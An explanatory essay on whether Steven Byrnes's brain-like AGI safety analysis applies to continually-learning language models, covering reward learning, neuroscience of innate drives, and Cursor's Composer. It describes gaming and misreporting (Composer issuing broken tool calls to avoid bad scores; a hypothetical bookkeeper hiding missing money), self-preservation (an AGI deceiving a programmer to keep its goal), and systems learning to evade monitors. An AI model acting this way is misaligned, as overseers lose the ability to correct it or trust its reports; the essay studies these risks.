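# Are language models that keep learning brain-like enough for brain-like AGI safety analysis to apply?

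## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly a system that can do all the intellectual work people can do. Brain-like AGI, which nobody has built yet, would do that work using the same principles of learning and planning as the human brain. The term comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who has written about the risks of such a system since 2022. He thinks nobody yet knows how to build one that would care whether people live or die.

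Today's most capable AI systems are large language models, which work differently from brains. But they are beginning to gain the ability to keep learning after release, as brains keep learning through life, which raises the question of whether Byrnes's analysis now applies to them. One answer is that the likeness is superficial, because a language model has no inborn drives, learns by a mathematical procedure that the cortex probably does not use, and starts from an enormous amount of human writing.

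An apprentice joiner's first month of work shows how a person's learning is both like and unlike that of a language model that keeps learning. She cuts her first tenon too loose, feels the joint wobble, and cuts the next one tighter. The master's silence about the first one hurts her. Sanding bores her, but she stays late to try a plane that nobody has asked her to use. By the fourth week she can set the chisel at the right angle while talking about something else. Her experiences change her without anyone having to collect them and decide which ones should.

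A language model could spend the month writing software. One such model is Composer, run by Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how it learns from its users. Cursor collects billions of words and word fragments from people's exchanges with the model and turns their reactions into scores. It uses the scores to adjust all of the model's internal numbers, tests the adjusted version for signs of damage, and releases it. One round takes about five hours, so about 140 fit in a month. In a live comparison on one version of the model, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These figures are small and come from Cursor itself, but they do measure a lasting gain from the model's own work.

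The joiner and Composer both got better at a job by doing it. The joiner's own nature determined what stung or bored her, whereas engineers at Cursor chose what would count as success for Composer. Composer had also been trained on a large part of what people have written about programming before it started work.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. The weights determine the network's output for any given input, and training the network means changing them.

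*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage. The developer feeds the network mostly human-written text and has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) at every position. The network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the penalty, and adjusts every weight a little in that direction. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a network that continues a text much as people would have. Byrnes estimates that a person reading twenty-four hours a day would need about a hundred years to read just the computer code in one older training collection.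 *Text prior* here means the tendencies that a model carries from pretraining into everything it learns afterwards.

*Post-training* covers whatever the developer does next to shape the model's behaviour. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the weights shift to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The two main varieties differ in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the score. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes RLHF as maximising reward over a model of preferences. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the output by checking whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Cursor's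 method is closer to RLHF because the signal comes from people, although they give it during their own work rather than as hired judges.

Pretraining and post-training both change the weights. A model also responds to its *context*, the text it is given as input, which includes its instructions, any supplied documents and the conversation so far. If the context includes the manual for an unfamiliar machine, the model can answer questions about the machine without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and its effects end with the session unless a program saves notes and places them in the context of a later one.

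*Continual learning* means lasting improvement from experience after release. A model can improve through changes to its weights, as at Cursor, or by consulting stored notes and memories while its weights stay fixed. Writers disagree about whether to count both. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who earlier worked on models of the cortex, counts both. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) uses "memory" for any learning during use that persists beyond a single session, whether it is stored in a database or in the weights. Byrnes defines "real" continual learning more narrowly. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he requires permanent changes to the weights and new learning that can build on earlier new learning with no apparent limit, as it did when people invented mathematics and science with no one to copy from. This second property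 is *open-ended* continual learning, and a system can change its weights permanently without much open-ended learning. When a reader asked whether an agent with a database of notes was a continual learner, Byrnes answered that it was not one in his sense, but that the reader was free to use the term differently.

Byrnes's version of the apprentice is Joe, who spends a month studying introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today and as he will be after the month, but can't imitate the process that leads from one to the other, at least not in a way that would extend to a person who spends years building a field of knowledge absent from the training data. This claim concerns a model whose weights stay fixed while it imitates a learner. Byrnes expressly sets aside the case where engineers add a separate procedure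 that keeps changing the weights. Composer belongs to that case, as do the systems that make the question of brain-likeness pressing.

### What Byrnes means by brain-like AGI

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, chiefly the cortex, which starts without knowledge, and a steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies inborn drives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports his rough estimate that the learning subsystem makes up 96% of the brain. The steering subsystem determines what the learner "is being asked to learn", as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* puts it. A brain-like AGI would reproduce this arrangement in software.

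Brain-like AGI need not reproduce much else about the brain. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), an essay comparing the safety of brain-like AGI with that of language models, Byrnes writes that he does not mean spiking networks (networks of artificial neurons that communicate in timed pulses, as biological ones do), whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain into a computer), or a search for intelligence by simulated evolution. The system may or may not have human-like drives and goals.

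The last exclusion, that of human drives, matters because the programmers would choose what replaces them. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a summary of the latest revision of his main series of posts, Byrnes explains that the program would contain a slot for a reward function, the rule that scores what happens to the system. The programmers could put anything they liked into it. In humans, evolution filled that slot with pain, hunger and (he argues) the roots of compassion. If the programmers fill theirs badly, the result is an AGI with no concern for human welfare. A brain-like AGI in Byrnes's sense may therefore have motives that no animal ever had, and much of his worry is that it would.

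Byrnes also says that such a system would use a yet-to-be-invented form of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". The system would learn a model of the world that predicts what would follow from an action. A part called the critic would learn to estimate how much future reward to expect from a situation, and a part called the actor would use those estimates to choose what to do. The closest existing system that Byrnes names is MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games by learning to predict how they would unfold and planning ahead. In *Foom & Doom 2* he judges that, for safety purposes, brain-like AGI would have more in common with MuZero than with language models, though it would not be quite like either.

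Byrnes measures the "general" in AGI against what people, and whole societies, can do without outside help. One of his examples is writing a business plan, founding the company and building it up over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human intervention. He thinks today's language models fall far short of that. He doesn't specify exactly where AGI begins, because his analysis doesn't require it.

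### The argument in five steps

With these terms in hand, the case against applying Byrnes's analysis to language models can be set out as follows.

1. A language model has no innate steering subsystem. Nothing in it corresponds to the hypothalamus and brainstem, with their evolved drives and reward signals.
2. A language model learns by gradient descent, and the cortex learns by different rules.
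3. A language model begins its career with a prior distilled from human text, and a newborn brain does not.
4. Therefore a language model is not brain-like in any meaningful sense, even if it keeps learning after release.
5. Therefore safety analyses of brain-like AGI do not apply to it.

Even if the first three statements are true, the fourth does not follow from them. Any two things are similar in countless ways and different in countless others, and the first three statements don't establish which similarities are "meaningful". The step to the fifth statement has the same gap. For example, an electric car has a different motor from a petrol car, different fuel and usually no multi-speed gearbox. A study of exhaust fumes is useless for it, but a study of braking distances on wet roads still applies, with a correction for the weight of the battery. To tell which study carries over, one has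 to look at what each study depends on, because even a long list of differences between the cars wouldn't show this.

The argument also needs the premise that the safety analysis depends on inborn drives, the learning rules of the cortex, and a start without human text, or on enough of these that it fails without them. The conclusion then follows from the differences and this premise together. This makes the fourth step unnecessary, because whether a language model counts as "brain-like" no longer matters for safety.

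The premise also has to be about brain-like AGI, the machine Byrnes is worried about. The first three steps compare a language model with a human brain, which has some features that the machine lacks. A language model can therefore differ from the brain without differing from brain-like AGI. For example, a language model does not get hungry, but a brain-like AGI very probably wouldn't either.

This suggests that a difference matters if the safety analysis relies on the feature that differs. To test each of the three differences, we can take a particular conclusion of the analysis, find the property of the system it depends on, and check whether, and to what degree, a language model that keeps learning has that property. The answer may well vary between conclusions, in which case the fifth step is true of some of Byrnes's analysis and false of the rest.

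Byrnes's own practice fits the test. When he finished the first version of his series, he was already comparing algorithms to brain-like AGI by the features that bear on safety and setting the others aside. He wrote in *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series just finished* that no known algorithm matches brain-like AGI, but that the actor-critic family resembles it in many of the ways that matter for safety.

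A small case from Cursor illustrates the test. Its model, Composer, calls on software tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor's engineers at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that the model then learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never bring a bad score. The engineers closed the loophole by counting broken calls as failures. Byrnes predicts this type of behaviour for brain-like AGI. He argues that a system rewarded for finding clever solutions will also find clever ways around the purpose of the reward, because no principled line separates the two. His reasoning depends on an imperfect reward function and a capable learner that pursues it, not on a hypothalamus, cortical learning rules or the absence of human text. Composer differs from a brain on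 all three counts and still found a loophole. The episode was minor and the repair routine, so it is no evidence for the graver predictions, each of which has its own grounds, but it does show that the fifth step cannot hold for every prediction.

The fifth step is also weaker than it may sound. If an analysis of brain-like AGI does not apply to language models, that removes one set of reasons for worry, but other reasons may remain, and some may apply only to language models.

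### Who holds which part

The five steps are a composite. Their parts come from several authors, and none of the works named so far puts forward the whole.

Byrnes comes closest to making this argument, though it would limit the scope of his own analysis. He calls language models and brain-like AGI "profoundly different algorithm classes" and warns against extrapolating from one to the other, which is very nearly the fourth step. But his grounds differ from the ones listed above, and he doesn't rely on the use of gradient descent. He regards brain-like AGI as a special case of machine learning, and he told a reader of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that he expects someone to invent real continual learning sooner or later and that it may well run on gradient descent. Human text matters to him mainly because of what pretraining does with it. He argues that a language model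 gets its abilities overwhelmingly from a peculiar kind of imitation, in which predictions of what a person would write turn directly into what the model writes. He finds nothing like that in biology, not even when children copy adults.

Byrnes also uses the difference for another purpose. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he responds to optimists who see a chatbot follow instructions sensibly and infer that future AGI will do the same. For them, a deep difference between the two kinds of system is a reason for alarm. The five-step argument uses the same difference as a reason for calm about language models. Byrnes does not offer that reassurance, and he says that he does not want to play down the problems language models already cause. Moreover, he separates imitators from reinforcement learners in general, not just from brain-like AGI. A model like Composer belongs partly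 to both groups, because it began as an imitator and reinforcement learning now updates it several times a day. His conclusion about language models depends on the claim that imitation still supplies most of their capabilities, and that proportion can change.

Herd rejects most or all of the fifth step. He expects agents built from language models, once they have memory and can direct their own learning, to share many of the problems that Byrnes foresees for brain-like AGI. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, he argues that companies will pay for agents that remember, because a person with dense amnesia, who keeps all her old skills but can form no new memories, could do simple office work from written instructions but would struggle with almost anything else. Herd then matches the available techniques to kinds of human memory: context management to working memory,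 retrieval of stored records to memory for events, and further training of the weights to general knowledge and skill. The match is in function, so it would hold even if the underlying mechanisms had nothing in common.

The implication for safety, in Herd's account, is that an agent's goals can in effect change without anyone altering them. A child, for example, might become a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some animals or AIs count as people, store that conclusion, and from then on apply the same values to them. This reasoning requires a system that acts on its beliefs and keeps new ones, but it doesn't depend on inborn drives or a particular learning rule. Herd had little evidence for it in April 2025. He knew of no agent with the kind of long-term memory he had in mind, and he described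 the early signs of changing values in chatbots as noisy.

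## Which features of the brain does the safety analysis of brain-like AGI depend on?

Byrnes derives his predictions about brain-like AGI from a loop in which rewards train a system to judge plans, and the system acts on the plans it judges best. Each failure he predicts starts at a particular place in that loop, so we can use that place to identify which features of the brain the prediction depends on.

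### From reward to action

Suppose a bakery owner uses a brain-like AGI as her bookkeeper. After each job she reports whether she is satisfied, and the reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Byrnes sets out the machinery that would turn her answers into behaviour in *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of his series, which he last revised in January 2026. Applied to the bookkeeper, it works like this:

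1. The system learns a *world model*, a web of concepts and expectations about ledgers, banks and the owner, largely by predicting what it will observe next.
2. It generates a plan, and the world model supplies what would probably follow.
3. The *value function*, a learned estimate of future reward, grades the plan. A poor grade makes the system drop the plan and generate another.
4. The system carries out a plan with a good grade.
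5. The owner answers, the reward function converts her answer into a score, and the value function shifts to predict such scores better. The world model takes in what happened, and the loop starts again.

This is the actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning that Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to use, with the value function as the critic.

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. Byrnes thinks the value function copes by something like temporal difference learning, which moves the estimate for each situation towards the estimate for the situation that came next:

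V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

V(s) is the estimated value of the present situation, V(s′) is that of the next one, and r is any reward received in between. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the bookkeeper values a balanced ledger at 0.5 and the next situation, in which the owner opens a tidy report, at 0.8. If there is no reward yet, γ is 1 and α is 0.1, the value of the balanced ledger rises to 0.53. Over many jobs, the steps that usually lead to the owner's "yes" gain value, starting with those closest to it.

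At the end of one month, £400 is missing. The bookkeeper's value function scores three plans: 0.6 for searching for the error and delivering the accounts two days late, 0.5 for reporting the gap, and 0.9 for entering £400 under "sundries" and delivering tidy accounts on time. The bookkeeper enters the £400 under "sundries", the owner reports that she is satisfied, and similar plans get a slightly higher score next month.

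The value function gave the grades, because the reward function had nothing to score until the owner answered. Much of what follows depends on that delay.

### Why Byrnes compares it to MuZero

MuZero, the game-playing program that Byrnes uses as a comparison, uses a similar loop. It estimates the value of positions, searches through possible continuations and learns from the results. It needs no examples of human play. When it makes a brilliant move, its search and past rewards explain why.

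In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects that when a brain-like AGI does something skilful, it will be because the action was part of a plan that the system favoured based on its current and past rewards. He sees MuZero as similar in this respect, but he thinks today's language models owe their skill mainly to imitation.

The resemblance is limited, since MuZero estimates one number for each position, whereas Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have a value function with many dimensions. He also concedes that existing reinforcement learning does well at chess and Pac-Man but fails in many other settings. The algorithm he has in mind would make long plans in the open world and sometimes succeed at something unprecedented on the first attempt, as people did with the moon landing. His forecast therefore assumes a large advance on MuZero that nobody has yet made.

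MuZero is an artificial neural network that learns by gradient descent, and it has no cortex or human drives. If it is a good guide to the dangers of brain-like AGI, those dangers can't depend on having a cortex or human drives.

### Rewards that miss the point

The entry under "sundries" is an example of *specification gaming*. The owner wanted accurate books, but the reward depends only on whether she says she is satisfied. Byrnes connects the problem with Goodhart's law: when people optimise a measure of what they want, they get a lot of what it captures and lose the rest. He gives the example of a Tetris-playing program that avoided losing by pausing the game forever. In another case, an automated search for image classifiers produced one that worked out the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive.

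Byrnes agrees that a more intelligent AI bookkeeper would surely know that the owner wants accurate books, but he denies that knowing her intention would make the system adopt it. In the loop, the knowledge goes into the world model, where it helps to predict her answers. It doesn't by itself make the system value accurate books. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and meant us to eat our children. We would understand what they intended and still refuse.

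Rewarding the system for "doing what the owner means" doesn't solve the problem, because something still has to score whether it did. If the owner presses a reward button whenever she thinks the system has understood her, the system gets rewarded for button presses, whether or not it has understood her. Byrnes warns that a sufficiently capable system might torture people to make them press the button.

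### Values that come apart from rewards

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system can pursue an unintended goal even when its reward function scores everything correctly. In Byrnes's loop this can happen because many different value functions fit the same history of rewards. If every report that pleased the owner also had a green tick from the accounting software, the bookkeeper may have learned to value the tick.

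Byrnes thinks other researchers overrate this problem because they picture a model that finishes training and then goes to work. The bookkeeper never finishes training, so if the owner notices that a ticked report is full of errors, she reports that she is dissatisfied, and the tick loses value. He makes two exceptions. The first is an irreversible action, such as rewriting the reward function or sending a copy of the system elsewhere, which may do damage that a later correction can't undo. The second is "deliberate incomplete exploration". His example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because she doesn't want to become addicted, and so never has the experience that would have changed her values. A bookkeeper might likewise avoid experiences that it expects to change its goals.

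This reassurance about ordinary cases holds only if rewards follow actions promptly. If the owner judges only one job in twenty, a mistaken value can guide a lot of work before a reward corrects it. The correction also pulls the value function towards the reward, which may be wrong. Byrnes infers that a value function that predicted rewards perfectly would rate a plan for seizing control of the rewards very highly, while one that predicted them badly would be misaligned by definition. He concludes that designers should welcome an update only if it brings the system closer to what they intended, even when a different update would predict rewards better.

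### Plans that take the programmers into account

Programmers usually deal with such failures by trial and error. If a boat in a racing game collects points by going in circles, they add waypoints to the reward function and retrain the agent. Byrnes expects this approach to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for quite a while, and then to fail suddenly.

His reason is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. He imagines an AGI with the goal of curing cancer, whose programmer opens her laptop to change that goal. The AGI's world model predicts that letting her do so would make a cure less likely, so that plan gets a poor grade and the AGI drops it. It next evaluates tricking her into leaving the goal alone. That plan gets a good grade because it makes a cure more likely,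 not because the AGI fears death.

The prediction requires preferences about the state of the world weeks or more ahead, and a planner good enough to foresee what the programmers will do. Byrnes calls preferences about future states *consequentialist*. He thinks a powerful system can also have other kinds of preferences, because people care about how they act along the way too, and societies of such people still developed science and a global economy. He hopes brain-like AGI could have a similar mixture, but says researchers haven't yet worked out how to build it in.

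### Motives that change with knowledge

An AI bookkeeper that passed every test in January may have different motives by December, even if nobody has changed its code. As it learns, it generates kinds of plans it has never tried, and its value function has to score them by their resemblance to old ones. Byrnes regards this weakness as central to intelligence, since the purpose of an intelligent system is to come up with new ideas.

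Learning can also change the concepts that define a goal. The bookkeeper may at first assume that the owner has one consistent set of wishes. Later it learns that she wants honest figures but also hates bad news, so "do what she wants" no longer determines what to do about the missing £400. Byrnes calls this an *ontological crisis* and stresses that nobody can predict when one will happen. In his most extreme example, an AGI is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, decides that everything has a mind, and stops valuing human lives more than rocks.

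How much a system could change after testing depends on whether its learning is open-ended. Byrnes lists three ingredients of open-ended learning: generating new ideas, selecting the ones that work, and building further ideas on them. A system with all three could become very different from the one its makers tested.

A capable system might also resist changes to its goals, good or bad, for the same reason that the cancer-curing AGI deceives its programmer. Designers would therefore need the system to be too weak to interfere with its training at first, and to endorse being corrected by the time it was strong enough to interfere, a transition Byrnes finds terrifying.

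### Supervisors who lack what the system has learned

One popular proposal is to have weaker but trustworthy AIs check the work of stronger ones. The checkers can be slower, because they need to examine only a small sample. Byrnes objects that a system which keeps learning bases its decisions on knowledge that the checkers don't have. His example is an AGI that has spent six months working out the strategy and organisation of a new company. A checker that samples one decision in a thousand can't judge it without understanding the reasoning behind it, which would mean redoing most of the project. A checker that did catch up would also have taken in the new ideas that might have changed the first system's motives, so its makers could no longer be sure it was trustworthy.

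The difficulty of checking work from outside varies with the task. Anyone can confirm that a ledger agrees with a bank statement without knowing the bookkeeper's history, but it is much harder for an outsider to judge whether prepaying a flour mill was wise. The same would be true of a human bookkeeper, so this prediction depends on accumulated private knowledge, not on any feature specific to brains.

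### How a reward for good behaviour may teach concealment

Most reward functions score what a system does and what happens in the world, but not what the system was thinking. Byrnes calls these reward functions "behaviourist" and argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that they will teach a sufficiently capable system to avoid getting caught.

Suppose the bookkeeper hides errors in a hundred reports. The owner notices the errors in ninety reports and says she is dissatisfied, but she misses them in the other ten and says she is satisfied. A value function that treats all concealment as bad will mispredict the reward for those ten. One that treats concealment as bad only when she is likely to notice could predict all hundred correctly, and training favours better predictions. If she becomes more vigilant and misses the errors in only one report, the second value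 function's advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear.

Byrnes argues that a system could learn to hide errors only when it won't be caught, even though "never hide errors" is a simpler rule. MuZero's value function can presumably learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue, and he thinks an exception for undetected rule-breaking is no harder to learn. Another suggestion is to plant fake opportunities for misconduct and punish the system for taking them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. The prisoner learns which attempts fail, but if a riot later leaves the gate open and the guards dead, he will still walk out. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, hopes to rely on a reward function that becomes smarter along with the system it trains. Byrnes grants that AI monitors might keep the system from going very far wrong, but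 he thinks it will still learn to evade them as long as they miss something.

He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the highest-scoring strategy. A reader of one of his later essays objected that if safe opportunities to cheat are rare and the penalties are heavy, a system that always looks for such opportunities might score lower than one that simply follows the rules.

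Other work suggests that the outcome depends on how strong and varied the reward training is, and on what tendencies the system had beforehand. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a "behavioral selection model" in which a pattern of thought is more likely to prevail if it was likely to begin with and if the behaviour it produces gets it selected. *Physics of RL* applies this idea to reasoning about how to get reward. In its toy mathematical model, such reasoning can come to dominate even from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough, though this result is only theoretical. The value function of a brain-like AGI starts out random, so the AGI would have no established habit of honesty to counteract such reasoning. Byrnes says the argument would apply equally well to future language models if their competence came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

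### Two sources of competence

Byrnes makes his most general claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people. If an AI founded a company and ran it well for years, something must explain how it found the right actions, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the system searches for actions that will bring about the future it aims for, which he calls consequentialism, or it imitates skilled people.

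He argues that only consequentialist search is ruthless by default, meaning indifferent to people's welfare and to norms except where they affect the goal. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are designed to maximise an objective by any available means. If the objective is for a person to be happy, such an algorithm will look for whatever is most likely to make her happy, which might be drugging her by force. An imitator copies people, and most people would never consider doing that.

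Humans plan and pursue goals but mostly aren't ruthless, which seems to contradict the claim. Byrnes attributes their lack of ruthlessness to social instincts that evolution built into the human reward function. He thinks AGI designers could probably achieve something similar, though no one yet knows how. His claim therefore applies only to systems with the kinds of reward function that engineers now know how to write.

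Several readers questioned whether there are only two explanations. The reader with the most developed reply pointed out that people constantly learn from things that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor obviously the pursuit of a goal. People also interpret experience through values they already hold, and this often strengthens those values. An AI might learn the same way, checking new lessons against its existing character while its developers kept training that character. Another reader suggested that a model could reason at length, write up its best conclusions and train on them.

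Byrnes answers by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would produce anything like the science and industry that people have built since 30,000 BC. To do so, they would have to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would enter their weights and later ideas would build on those errors, until their work became nonsense. To prevent this, they would need some test of success. Byrnes thinks such a test amounts to an objective, and that further training would optimize ruthlessly for it as the influence of human text faded.

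This argument deals fairly well with learning from surprise. Noticing that dark clouds come before rain improves a world model, but something else has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The argument is less convincing against continued character training, because the box shuts out the human developers who would provide it. Also, some tests of success don't reward long-term scheming. A program that checks mathematical proofs tests ideas without scoring anything about the distant future, and Byrnes himself says that deception and resistance are useful because of preferences about the distant future. He would still need to argue that progress across all of science requires a more dangerous kind of test.

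His case for exactly two explanations also rests on a survey of known methods. He grants that conventional programming can do impressive things, doubts that it leads to superintelligence, and says that he would probably have heard of another promising approach if one existed. This makes it sensible to expect one of the two, but it doesn't rule out mixtures, particularly in systems that fall well short of the box.

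### Which assumptions the analysis needs

Byrnes uses the brain in his argument before he gets to the loop. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he offers the human cortex as proof that some undiscovered learning algorithm can invent sciences and run companies. The cortex has roughly a hundred million repeating units, and nobody knows how they work. This example supports his forecast that someone will eventually build brain-like AGI, and perhaps his forecast that it will need surprisingly little computing power, but he doesn't use it to derive the failures.

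The safety analysis also doesn't depend on the brain's biological learning rule. The formula for temporal difference learning gives the direction in which an estimate should move, and either neurons or computer chips could make the change. The analysis doesn't require human drives either, and Byrnes would be less worried if he knew how to reproduce the sociable ones. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) raised a related worry about pretrained networks in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They argued that AGI systems trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively.

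| Assumption | Does the analysis need it? | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Strong learning from reward | Yes | Specification gaming; learning to avoid detection |
| Planning with a learned world model | Yes | Irreversible mistakes; plans that get round the programmers |
| Preferences about the distant future | For some failures | Resistance to shutdown and correction |
| Lasting updates that build on one another | For some failures | Changing motives; supervisors who fall behind. Prompt updates also correct ordinary goal misgeneralisation |
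| Rewards that score only behaviour | For one failure | Learning "do not get caught" |
| Little imitation of people | Yes | Ruthlessness by default |
| The anatomy of the cortex | No | Supports only the forecast that such an AGI is possible |
| A biological learning rule | No | Any procedure that fits value estimates to rewards will do |
| Human drives | No | Byrnes predicts the failures for systems without human social drives |

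## Do language models lack the innate drives that steer a brain?

Language models lack hunger, pain and loneliness, so the first of the three differences is real. But the failures Byrnes predicts come from having a reward function, and developers train language models with reward functions too. How much the difference matters depends on what drives do for a brain and how far a language model's training rewards can do the same.

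### How fixed instincts steer a brain that learns

In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series, Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the part of a tax program that attaches an extra form if the taxpayer lives in Texas. The steering subsystem contains many specific rules that evolution built into the genome. One produces goosebumps in the cold, and another responds to undernourishment by causing hunger, making food more rewarding, and lowering fertility and sensitivity to pain. Some rules work without learning. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead connects directly to a circuit for running away, so a mouse can flee from the first bird it ever sees.

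The steering subsystem's rewards largely determine what the learning subsystem learns. Byrnes thinks the human and squirrel cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms. In an example he admits is oversimplified, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status because their brainstems reward different behaviors.

It is harder to explain why the apprentice joiner felt hurt when the master said nothing about her loose tenon, because her steering subsystem has no representation of masters or tenons. Those concepts formed in her cortex as she learned, and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will hold them. This is a version of the *symbol grounding problem*.

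Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Fear of spiders shows how one of them would work:

1. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to a small skittering shape, and the person's heart starts to race.
2. A reflex pulls her attention to the spider and interrupts whatever she was daydreaming about. Otherwise she might learn to fear the daydream.
3. A predictor, probably in the striatum or amygdala, receives signals from many neurons in the cortex. It learns which of them are active when her heart races, and strengthens its connections to those.
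4. Later, someone tells her there is a spider behind her. The word activates some of the same cortical neurons, the predictor responds, and its output sets her heart racing although she can't see a spider.

Asterisk applies the idea to laughter. Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo, which combine a hint of danger with safety, and over the years a predictor could learn to trigger laughter at increasingly abstract combinations of the two. The joiner's hurt could have developed similarly, starting with an infant's reaction to an angry voice. Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of these predictors. One of them, the brain's counterpart of the bookkeeper's value function, estimates how rewarding a thought is overall.

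Byrnes is confident about this general mechanism but less so about how it produces compassion. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he proposes that when the brain registers another person, it briefly ignores signals from its own body. If the cortex simulates a feeling at that moment, the steering subsystem treats the feeling as the other person's. Another circuit could then make that person's pleasure rewarding if we like them, or their suffering rewarding if we hate them. Byrnes calls his specific examples of such instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to his theory as a whole but grants that its details are far from validated.

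### Switching a mouse's social drives on and off

There is much firmer evidence that the hypothalamus contains cells for particular social behaviours, at least in rodents. Virgin male mice typically attack pups, while females and sexually experienced males care for them. *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior* (Wu, Autry and colleagues, 2014) traced this care to one group of neurons in the hypothalamus. Destroying those neurons severely impaired parenting in both sexes, and stimulating them in virgin males suppressed infanticide, according to the review *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*.

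Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, identify a different area, a small part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, as a key driver of aggression. When experimenters stimulated neurons there, mice attacked females, castrated males and even inanimate objects. Silencing the neurons reduced attacks, according to *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass*.

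The most detailed experiment, on loneliness, is in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers separated adult female mice from their siblings for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes and measured how long they spent in contact. The longer the mice had been alone, the more contact they sought, up to a limit at about five days, and an hour together was enough to satisfy them.

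The researchers then recorded from neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus, while the mice were alone and when they met again. One group of neurons was active during isolation and fell silent on reunion. Another group did the opposite. To find out whether these neurons caused the behaviour, the researchers made them responsive to light, so that they could switch them on or off:

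- Switching on the isolation neurons made mice that had been living in company seek more contact, as if they had been alone. Given two chambers, mice avoided the one where this happened.
- Switching off the isolation neurons in mice that really had been alone made them seek less contact.
- Switching on the reunion neurons also made isolated mice seek less contact, and mice preferred the chamber where this happened.
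- Switching off the reunion neurons had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that they may have missed some of the cells, or that mice have another way of registering that they have had enough company.

These tests used only six to eleven mice each, but their results are consistent with one another. Being alone activates an unpleasant signal, company activates a pleasant one, and each signal changes behaviour even when experimenters produce it artificially. This is close to what Byrnes means by an innate drive. The tests didn't examine his learned predictors or show whether similar cells underlie human compassion.

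In mice, the drive for company relies on touch, which is a crude measure of company. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider, but not touch them, still behaved as if they had been alone. Isolated mice that ran thirty times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth afterwards sought less contact with other mice, while a bare tunnel had no such effect. In recordings, the soft cloth inhibited over 90% of the isolation neurons. Cloth can therefore partly satisfy a drive for company, which is a natural case of specification gaming. Brains and language models both have crude reward functions.

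### Does the cortex start without knowledge?

The division into two subsystems depends on a disputed claim, which Byrnes defends in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. He thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum do nothing useful for an animal until they have learned something during its lifetime. In his account, they are born with learning rules, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each area learns, but their connections start out random, like the weights of an untrained network.

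Some of the evidence comes from newborns. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph's 2023 claim that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. If so, anything useful that a newborn does must come from elsewhere, chiefly the brainstem. But such evidence is hard to interpret. Scientists have argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue or just stick out their own at anything interesting. And by three months, a baby has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

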